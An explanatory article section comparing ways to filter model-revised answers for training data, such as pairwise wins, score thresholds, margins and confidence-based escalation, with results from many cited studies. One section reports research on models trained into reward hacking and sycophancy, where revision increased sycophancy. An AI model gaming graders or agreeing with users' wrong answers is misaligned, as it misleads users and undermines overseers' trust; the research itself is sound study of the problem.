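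The arithmetic result shows that filtering helps, but not that a relative filter is better than an absolute one. Each program scored either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), so every rewrite that beat its draft would also have passed a threshold of 1. The sentence task did allow partial improvements, such as using three of the five required words instead of two. Neither test trained the model that writes the first answer.

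Welleck and colleagues also found that a well-trained corrector can break programs that were right. Accuracy was therefore 73.5% when it rewrote every arithmetic program, compared with 78.2% when it rewrote only the wrong ones.

The best evidence on what a filter adds to revisions comes from Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*. They first trained Llama 3.1-8B to improve its own answers. The model then answered 5,000 new prompts and revised each answer three times. For the next round of training, they turned the four versions into preference pairs in two ways. One rule always preferred the last revision to the original, without using a judge. The other used a reward model to score all four versions and preferred the highest-scoring version to the lowest.

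The table shows win rates against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, the set of difficult prompts described earlier.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, first answer | Arena-Hard, first answer | AlpacaEval 2, after three revisions | Arena-Hard, after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this round of training | 19.1% | 17.4% | 28.8% | 23.5% |
| Last revision preferred to original | 23.9% | 22.0% | 37.4% | 31.1% |
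| Highest score preferred to lowest | 32.7% | 31.9% | 50.2% | 37.5% |

Both sets of pairs came from the same starting model and the same prompts. Training on unfiltered revisions improved first answers by 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, while using the reward model improved them by 13.6 points. After another round with 10,000 new prompts, the gap between the two methods grew to 16.6 points. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fixed rule's weaker results to noise in its pairs.

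Besides removing regressions, the reward model could choose the original or a middle version as the preferred answer. It always picked the pair with the widest gap in scores, so the selection was relative, with no minimum score. The size of the gap can itself affect training. In *COIG-P*, a 2025 study of Chinese preference data, results improved as the minimum gap rose to 2.0 points and then declined.

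### Training on answers above a fixed mark

The best-known tests of a score threshold don't involve revisions. They filter answers in general, and drop whatever fails.

| Source | Text being scored | Rule | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AlpaGasus* | Model-written answers to instructions | At least 4.5 out of 5 | 9,229 of 52,002 (18%) |
| *AlpaGasus*, looser version | The same answers | At least 4.0 out of 5 | About 39,000 (75%) |
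| Humpback | Web text with generated instructions | At least 4.5 out of 5 | 41,821 of 502,133 (8%) |
| Humpback, looser version | The same text | At least 4 out of 5 | 195,043 (39%) |

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) filtered Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 answers written by an OpenAI model. ChatGPT scored each answer for accuracy from 0 to 5, and the researchers chose a threshold of 4.5 after looking at the distribution of scores. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on the answers that passed and compared them with models trained on the full dataset. GPT-4 preferred the models trained on filtered data on all four test sets. In a smaller test with the 13-billion-parameter models, people preferred the answer from the model trained on filtered data on 63 of 160 prompts and the other model's on 33, with 64 ties.

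A model trained on 9,000 random answers did worse than the filtered model, so the benefit didn't come from using less data. Lowering the threshold τ from 4.5 to 4.0 kept four times as many answers and produced a model only about as good as one trained on the full dataset.

Dropping so many examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It scored 40.9% after training on everything, 38.8% after training on the answers the filter kept, and 36.9% after training on the random sample. The filter picked better examples than chance, but the answers it rejected were still useful for training.

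Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced the model Humpback in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They had a model write an instruction that each passage in a set of web text could answer. A model trained on 3,200 human-written examples scored the pairs, and the researchers trained on those that passed, then repeated the scoring with the improved model. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA got steadily better at following instructions as they added filtered pairs, but did not improve as they added unfiltered ones. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describes this filter as critical to the gains.

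OpenAI also uses a score filter in the safety training of its o-series reasoning models. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a process in which a model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that can read the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on the remaining examples, so that the new model learns to recall the policy for itself. The announcement doesn't give a cut-off or the share of answers kept. o1 did better than GPT-4o on a range of safety tests, but its training also included reinforcement learning with the same reward model, so the improvement is weak evidence of the filter's own effect.

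In *AlpaGasus* and Humpback, each prompt had only one candidate answer, so these experiments could not show how much harm a threshold does by keeping revisions that are worse than the originals. The results do show that filtering by a fixed threshold can improve a large dataset of uneven quality. A set of revisions may be more uniform, especially if the reviser has already repaired the worst answers, so a threshold would have less to remove.

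### Is revising better than picking a good first answer?

Any filter on revisions should be compared with the simpler method of generating several first answers and picking the best. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, on mathematics, programming and instruction following. In their benchmark, JETTS, a model wrote an answer and revised it up to nine times using a judge's critiques, and the judge then picked the best version. They compared that version with the judge's pick from ten first answers and with the single answer the model produced by always choosing the most likely next token.

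For each of the six judges that could write critiques, Zhou and colleagues divided the performance of the revised answers by that of each of the two alternatives and took the lower ratio. A result above 1 would mean that revising beat both. The averages ranged from 0.941 to 0.996, and revising did not clearly beat both on any dataset.

The researchers also looked closely at Llama 3.1-8B, which revised often. The judges chose its original answer more often than any single revision. When the researchers read more than 100 revisions, they found judges that praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, and judges that complained about the style of correct answers until the model changed them to wrong ones. A pairwise filter would catch some of these regressions, but it would mostly return the originals after compute had already been spent on the revisions.

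*Refine-n-Judge* seems to contradict this. GPT-4 chose the pipeline's final answers over the best of ten first answers 98.4% of the time, though the loop averaged only 3.4 rounds. But on three other datasets, GPT-4 chose the pipeline's answers over a single first answer only 85% to 89% of the time, even though one answer should be easier to beat than the best of ten. The advantage was also smaller on a task with checkable answers, producing an acronym for a title, where accuracy was 81.2% with revision and 74.8% with a single attempt. GPT-4 may therefore have chosen some of the revisions for their style.

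The training results in *ARIES* suggest that the reviser's skill explains much of the disagreement. After ordinary preference training, three rounds of revision lowered a model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.7% to 12.6%. After training that included revision, the same procedure raised a similar model's win rate from 18.6% to 27.1%. Zeng and colleagues also found that a model trained to revise learned more from its own revisions than from independently sampled answers when the same reward model selected both. JETTS used models without special training in revision and didn't train on the results, so it is a warning about weak revisers more than about revision in general.

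### Revisions can repeat a fault in the original

Training on revisions can strengthen a fault if the model that revises the answers shares it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of several faults. Some models learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Others learned sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user who gives the wrong greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each model then answered new prompts, revised its answers once, and trained on the unfiltered revisions.

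Training on these revisions reduced reward hacking by about 10 to 12 percentage points on average but increased sycophancy by 7.8. As a control, Africa and Mani also trained models on their own unrevised answers, which reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Much of the reduction in reward hacking therefore came from training on the models' own writing, while the increase in sycophancy seems to have come from revision. The conclusion about sycophancy is tentative because the control used fewer models and the researchers report a significant difference from it only for another method. The risk of sycophancy may be greatest early in training. Across the researchers' methods, it rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

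A pairwise filter might not help here, because the original and the revision may both confirm the user's wrong answer. A threshold rule could reject both if the judge checks the arithmetic. If the judge rewards agreement, both rules can make the problem worse. When Africa and Mani used an outside reward model to select answers, without revising them, sycophancy still increased.

They also prove when selecting the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s has the fault. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increases the share of faulty answers if η rises with s and reduces it if η falls. The same reasoning applies to a threshold. Suppose 30% of revisions are sycophantic, and the judge passes 80% of those and 60% of the rest. Sycophantic revisions then make up 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42) = 36% of the kept set.

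In the experiments, η, the rate of a fault at a given score, was usually almost the same across scores, so selecting revisions by score did little to make the fault more or less common. A developer can estimate η before training by labelling a sample of revisions for the fault and comparing its rates at different scores.

### The missing experiment

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an experiment on preference pairs in *AIR* (2025), which varied the answers' absolute scores but kept the score gaps between preferred and rejected answers similar. Models trained on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better across several benchmarks than models trained on pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. Models therefore seem to learn more from an improvement from 7 to 9 than from one from 1 to 3. But these pairs weren't originals and revisions, and the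 low-scoring pairs may have come from harder prompts.

*MetaCurate* (2026) combines comparisons with scores. A judge compares a sample of coding agents' work and decides which examples would be more useful for training. The researchers use those verdicts to choose a scoring filter, which scores the rest of the data one example at a time. This could make a threshold less work to design, but it doesn't show which rule selects better revisions.

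A direct test would apply both rules to the same originals and revisions, with the same judge and the same number of judge calls. For example, the judge could compare each pair in both orders for the pairwise rule and score each revision twice for the threshold rule. The researchers would set τ so that both rules kept the same number of revisions. With 20,000 prompts and the proportions from the first worked example, the training sets would be as follows.

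| Training set | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All originals | 20,000 | Baseline without revision |
| All revisions | 20,000 | Baseline without a filter |
| Random revisions | 14,520 | Baseline for the smaller sets |
| Revisions kept by each rule, other prompts dropped | 14,520 each | Compares the rules when rejected prompts are dropped |
| Revisions kept by each rule, originals for other prompts | 20,000 each | Compares the rules when every prompt stays |
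| Originals for the prompts each rule keeps | 14,520 each | Shows the effect of the mix of prompts |
| Revisions that only one rule keeps | 2,880 each | Tests the cases where the rules disagree |
| Originals for those same prompts | 2,880 each | Shows whether those revisions help or hurt |

The revisions that only one rule keeps matter most, because both rules would keep 80% of the same revisions and models trained on the full sets could look alike even if one rule made much better choices about the rest. Comparing the revisions that only the pairwise rule keeps with their originals would show whether a model benefits from training on improvements that still score below the threshold. The same comparison for revisions that only the threshold rule keeps would show how much harm comes from training on revisions that pass the threshold but are worse than their originals.

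This makes 13 training sets, or 65 runs if the researchers train on each set five times to measure random variation. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,002 answers in 80 minutes with four A100 processors. At that speed, the 65 runs would take about 21 hours, or more if the answers are longer.

The evaluation would need human judges, or at least a judge model from a different company, because a model trained on one judge's choices may learn to produce answers that judge favors. It should also report results separately for the prompts that the starting model answered worst.

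## When is it worth requiring both a win and a minimum score?

The pairwise rule and the threshold rule each keep a kind of bad revision that the other rejects. The pairwise rule keeps the six-hour rice answer, and the threshold rule keeps the shortened answer that lost its warning about reheating. A pipeline that requires both a win and a minimum score, or *floor*, rejects both. Two imperfect filters also reject more good revisions than one, so requiring both is worth it when both kinds of bad revision are common and the developer would still have enough data.

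### The combined rule

For each prompt, the pipeline takes these steps:

1. Score the revision, and reject it if the score is below the floor.
2. Compare each surviving revision with its original, once in each order.
3. Keep the revision if it wins both times, and otherwise reject it.
4. After a rejection, train on the original if its own score reaches the floor. If it doesn't, drop the prompt or revise again.

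In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and a perfect judge, the combined rule keeps 58% of revisions, compared with 73% for either rule alone. The kept revisions have an average quality of 0.90 and an average gain of 0.57, both higher than under either single rule. Part of this advantage comes from keeping fewer revisions. The combined rule is a compromise between two stricter single rules that would also keep 58%. A higher score threshold would give an average quality of 1.05, and a pairwise rule that required a larger gain would give an average gain of 0.64.

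The check on the original in step 4 is easy to forget. With it, 582 of the example's 1,000 prompts get an acceptable revision that beats the original, and 176 get an acceptable original. Without it, the other 242 get unacceptable originals. One of these says rice keeps for most of the day, and the rejected revision, which says six hours, would have been a less harmful target.

Revising again can rescue some of these prompts. *PseudoBridge* (2025) scores model-written pseudo-code on five qualities and revises it until it reaches a minimum score of 4.0. It reports that most failing samples reach that minimum within one or two rounds. Each extra attempt is another chance for a lucky score, so the pipeline should limit the number of attempts and drop any prompt that still fails at the limit.

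### How many judge calls does it take?

Scoring a revision takes one call, and comparing it with the original in both orders takes two. If 73% of revisions reach the minimum score, scoring first and comparing only those revisions takes an average of 1 + 2 × 0.73 = 2.46 calls per revision. Scoring the original whenever a revision falls below the minimum adds an average of 0.27 calls. When a revision reaches the minimum but loses both comparisons, the original is probably acceptable too, so a developer might not score it.

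Comparing first takes 2 + w calls per revision on average, where w is the share of revisions that win in both orders, because only those need a score. Scoring first takes 1 + 2s calls on average, where s is the share that reach the minimum score. Comparing first therefore takes fewer calls when s is greater than (1 + w) / 2.

| Reach the floor | Win both orders | Calls, scoring first | Calls, comparing first |
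|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 2.46 | 2.73 |
| 95% | 42% | 2.90 | 2.42 |

The second row describes a reviser that almost never writes anything unacceptable but often fails to improve on the original. A low minimum score then rejects so few revisions that scoring them all first wastes calls. Stopping after a lost first comparison reduces the number of calls in either order. With a perfect judge and the shares in the first row, scoring first would take about 2.3 calls and comparing first about 2.5.

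These counts assume that every call uses the same amount of compute. If a small reward model does the scoring and a large language model does the comparing, scoring first nearly always uses less. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a library for preparing training data. Its toxicity filter starts with a small classifier that accepts text scoring below 0.1 and rejects text scoring above 0.5. Only the cases in between go to a language model.

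### A margin is a cheaper version of both tests

A pipeline can replace the comparison with the margin rule. Adding a floor then requires no extra calls, because the pipeline already has the revision's score. The combination takes two calls, has no position bias, and supplies the score the fallback uses. But separate scores often miss real differences, as Landesberg's results showed, and each score adds its own noise.

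With the score noise of 0.6 used earlier, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. The table treats scores as continuous. With whole-number scores, any lead is at least one point.

| True gain | Passes a margin of 0 | Passes a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 1% |
| −0.5 | 28% | 4% |
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 88% |

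A margin of zero keeps half of the revisions that are equal in quality to the original. A margin of one point keeps only 12% of them, but it rejects half of the revisions that are a point better. Averaging four scores per answer takes eight calls per pair and halves the noise, so a margin of 0.5 keeps the same 12% of equal revisions and 88% of those that are a point better.

Errors that affect both scores equally still cancel, but a bias that affects only the revision's score does not. Suppose the judge gives long answers an extra 0.7 points and the reviser turns a short answer into a long one. An equally good revision then leads by 0.7 points on average and clears a one-point margin 36% of the time.

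*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) gives an example of a zero margin. During reinforcement learning, a second model refines the answers of the model being trained, and a refined answer counts only if its reward is higher than the original's. Without this filter, some refinements scored lower than the originals. This became more common as the model being trained improved and its answers became harder to refine.

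Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, tested larger margins on pairs that resemble originals and revisions. A teacher model rewrote a rejected answer with as few changes as possible, and they trained a small reward model on the pairs whose scores differed by more than a set margin on a ten-point scale. They also dropped pairs that the teacher hadn't changed. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench was 79.0% with a margin of 1, 79.9% with 2, 80.2% with 3 and 79.9% with 4. They report 79.2% for a margin of 0, but their four category results average only 76.9%, so removing the smallest differences may have helped more than the reported average suggests. The differences among the larger margins are small enough to be chance.

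Zhou and colleagues also found that the teacher often gave near copies the same or almost the same score. They got clearer differences by showing the teacher the original's score and the revision history before asking for the new score. Reward models trained on those scores reached 78.7% on RewardBench, compared with 75.8% when the teacher scored the pair without this information. The method is risky for a filter, though. The history describes what was wrong with the original and how to improve it, so the teacher may raise the score because it expects an improvement.

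### Measuring how much a revision helps

A margin can also teach a reviser when to leave an answer alone. Chen and colleagues did this in *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning*, with labels based on how much a preliminary reviser raised each answer's score:

| Increase in score | Label |
|---|---|
| Above 1.0 | Major revision |
| Between 0.3 and 1.0 | Minor revision with 80% probability, otherwise no revision |
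| Below 0.3 | No revision with 80% probability, otherwise minor revision |

The random 20% is there in case the reviser gets better with more training. The final reviser learned to predict the label before writing its answer, so it could skip revising answers it was unlikely to improve.

This reduced the damage to good answers but didn't remove the need for a filter. When the final reviser changed one of the highest-ranked answers in the test set, the answer improved 55.7% of the time. That was a higher rate than for the other revisers, but about 44% of the changed answers still did not improve. Training a model on revised answers also brought only a modest benefit. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a larger model's answers gave it an MT-Bench score of 7.06, and fine-tuning it on revised versions of those answers gave 7.11. The best result, 7.32, came from training first on revisions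 of the model's own answers and then on revisions of the larger model's.

Comparisons can also have a margin if the judge states how strongly it prefers an answer. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators rated the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers used only pairs with the top two ratings for reward model training and direct preference optimisation. A revision pipeline could ask a judge for the same four ratings. The prompt should ask the judge to rate how important the change is, not how much text changed. Otherwise, the judge may rate a change from "six hours" to "two hours" as marginal.

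### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A third kind of margin is a minimum confidence for the judge. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a cut-off, and otherwise pass the pair to a stronger, more expensive judge. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no verdict.

The judge's own probability is usually too high to use as its confidence. One method instead prompts the judge up to five times, each time with examples of preferences from a different annotator, and averages the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on one benchmark, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.7 to 9.5 percentage points.

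People then label a calibration set, and the researchers try cut-offs from the strictest downwards. At each one, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the judge's rate of disagreement with people, stopping before the bound exceeds the allowed rate, α. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted verdicts agree with people at least 1 − α of the time. For example, if α and δ are both 10% and a cut-off accepts 200 labelled pairs, the judge can disagree with people on at most 14 of them (7%) for the researchers to be 90% confident that the true rate is below 10%.

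With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the method met it in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. The small Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 gave more than half of those verdicts, and GPT-4-turbo gave the other 43.5%. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the method gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs.

Whether this saves money depends on how the developer measures confidence. With one simulated annotator, judging the chatbot answers cost 66% as much as getting a single GPT-4 verdict on every pair, but with five it cost 285% as much. With a target of 80% and no GPT-4, the cost fell to 13%, and the judges covered 68.3% of pairs.

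*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) estimates confidence from two calls by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders. Its guarantee is looser because it holds on average over possible calibration sets, so with α = 10% it allows 19 errors in 200 accepted pairs instead of 14. Even so, at that level a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters could give a verdict on only 24.6% of MT-Bench pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B on 54.3%. Accepting every verdict to which a judge gave at least 90% probability would have covered far more pairs, but 18% to 25% of those verdicts were wrong.

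Both guarantees assume that the calibration pairs resemble the ones the judge will see. Jung and colleagues found that their guarantee still held when different models wrote the answers. Ties are a harder problem for revisions, because many revisions are about as good as their originals, and Badshah and colleagues removed ties from their data.

The guarantees also apply to all accepted verdicts taken together, whereas a filter keeps only those in favour of the revision. Suppose the judge gives 1,000 confident verdicts and 100 are wrong, as a 10% limit allows. If 300 of the verdicts favour the revision and all 100 errors are among them, a third of the kept revisions are mistakes. The developer can avoid this by choosing the cut-off using only labelled pairs in which the judge preferred the revision.

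When no judge can settle a pair, the original is usually a reasonable fallback if it reaches the minimum score. People also found these pairs harder, agreeing with each other 81.5% of the time, compared with 90.2% on the pairs the judges settled. If the unsettled pairs are few and important, people can decide them, as *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) proposes.

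### Recent pipelines that use both kinds of test

The most complete example is in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), where a system revises the instructional materials it gives to a student model and accepts a revision only if it passes one absolute test and three relative ones. For the absolute test, an auditor must rate the risk of leaking information below 0.15. For the relative tests, the student's average error must fall by more than 0.01, no more than 5% of its correct judgements may become wrong, and it must gain more correct judgements than it loses. The limit on new errors would also suit revised answers, since a revision can improve the overall score and still introduce a serious mistake.

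Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a minimum score differently for preference pairs. The preferred answer must score at least 0.7 and the rejected one below 0.7. This guarantees an acceptable winner but not a large difference. A pair scoring 0.71 and 0.69 qualifies, while one scoring 0.95 and 0.72 doesn't. If the preferred answer scores below 0.7, a model rewrites it to improve its weakest quality and the judge scores it again. The rule makes some sense for preference training, which learns from contrast, but for supervised fine-tuning it would discard every good revision of an acceptable original.

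Some evidence suggests that the winner's absolute quality matters even in preference training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on that of the rejected ones. A filter based only on the size of the improvement would not account for the winner's absolute quality.

A large improvement can also be a sign of a poor prompt. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) filter prompts by the quality of the rejected answer and the reward gap between the two answers, because they assume that poor prompts produce answers that are bad and vary widely. This filtering improved Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.4% and its Arena-Hard result by 8.7%. A developer who sets a large margin should therefore check whether it mostly selects badly written prompts whose first answers happened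 to be terrible.

### Two filters can discard too much

The main objection to the combined rule is that it rejects more good revisions than either test alone, because each revision must pass both. If each test passes 80% of good revisions and their errors are independent, only 64% pass both. As with a strict threshold alone, the good revisions lost are likely to be mostly for hard prompts, which narrows the data.

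Llama 3's developers had an earlier version of the model score its coding data, giving each answer one point for correct code and one for good style, and kept only answers with both points. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts. The developers fixed this by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until the answers passed. The minimum score alone caused this loss, so also requiring a win over the original would only have made it larger.

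When filtering data for general quality, the Llama 3 developers kept an example if its reward was in the top quarter or if Llama gave it the maximum rating, rather than requiring both. The two filters often disagreed, and accepting examples that passed either one found the most good examples in an internal test. In the normal-distribution example, accepting a revision that passes either rule would keep 87%, but it would bring back both the six-hour answer and the shortened one.

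Strict thresholds can reduce variety even when nothing is dropped. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) rewrote instructions whose worst answer scored below a threshold. Raising the threshold, which meant rewriting more instructions, generally improved the trained models. But very high thresholds made results worse with one training method, SimPO. The paper attributes this to less varied answers and weaker contrasts between them.

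A lower floor loses fewer prompts. The comparison already removes regressions, so the floor only has to exclude answers that are unfit for training. In the normal-distribution example, lowering the floor from −0.37 to −1 raises the share of revisions that pass both tests from 58% to 67%, close to the 73% that win the comparison. The share of prompts with no acceptable answer falls from 24% to 10%. The other 23% of prompts stay in the set if the developer falls back on originals that clear the floor. If answers just above −1 are dangerous, the developer can't lower the floor this far and needs better revisions for the hard prompts.

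A developer can check whether the second test is worth using by having people review the revisions that it alone rejects. Suppose 100 revisions meet the minimum score but lose the comparison with the original. If people prefer the original in 80 cases, most of the rejected revisions really are worse. If they prefer it in only 50, the comparison is no more accurate than chance, and the pipeline would do as well with the minimum score alone. To check the minimum score, people can read revisions that win the comparison but score too low, and count how many are acceptable.
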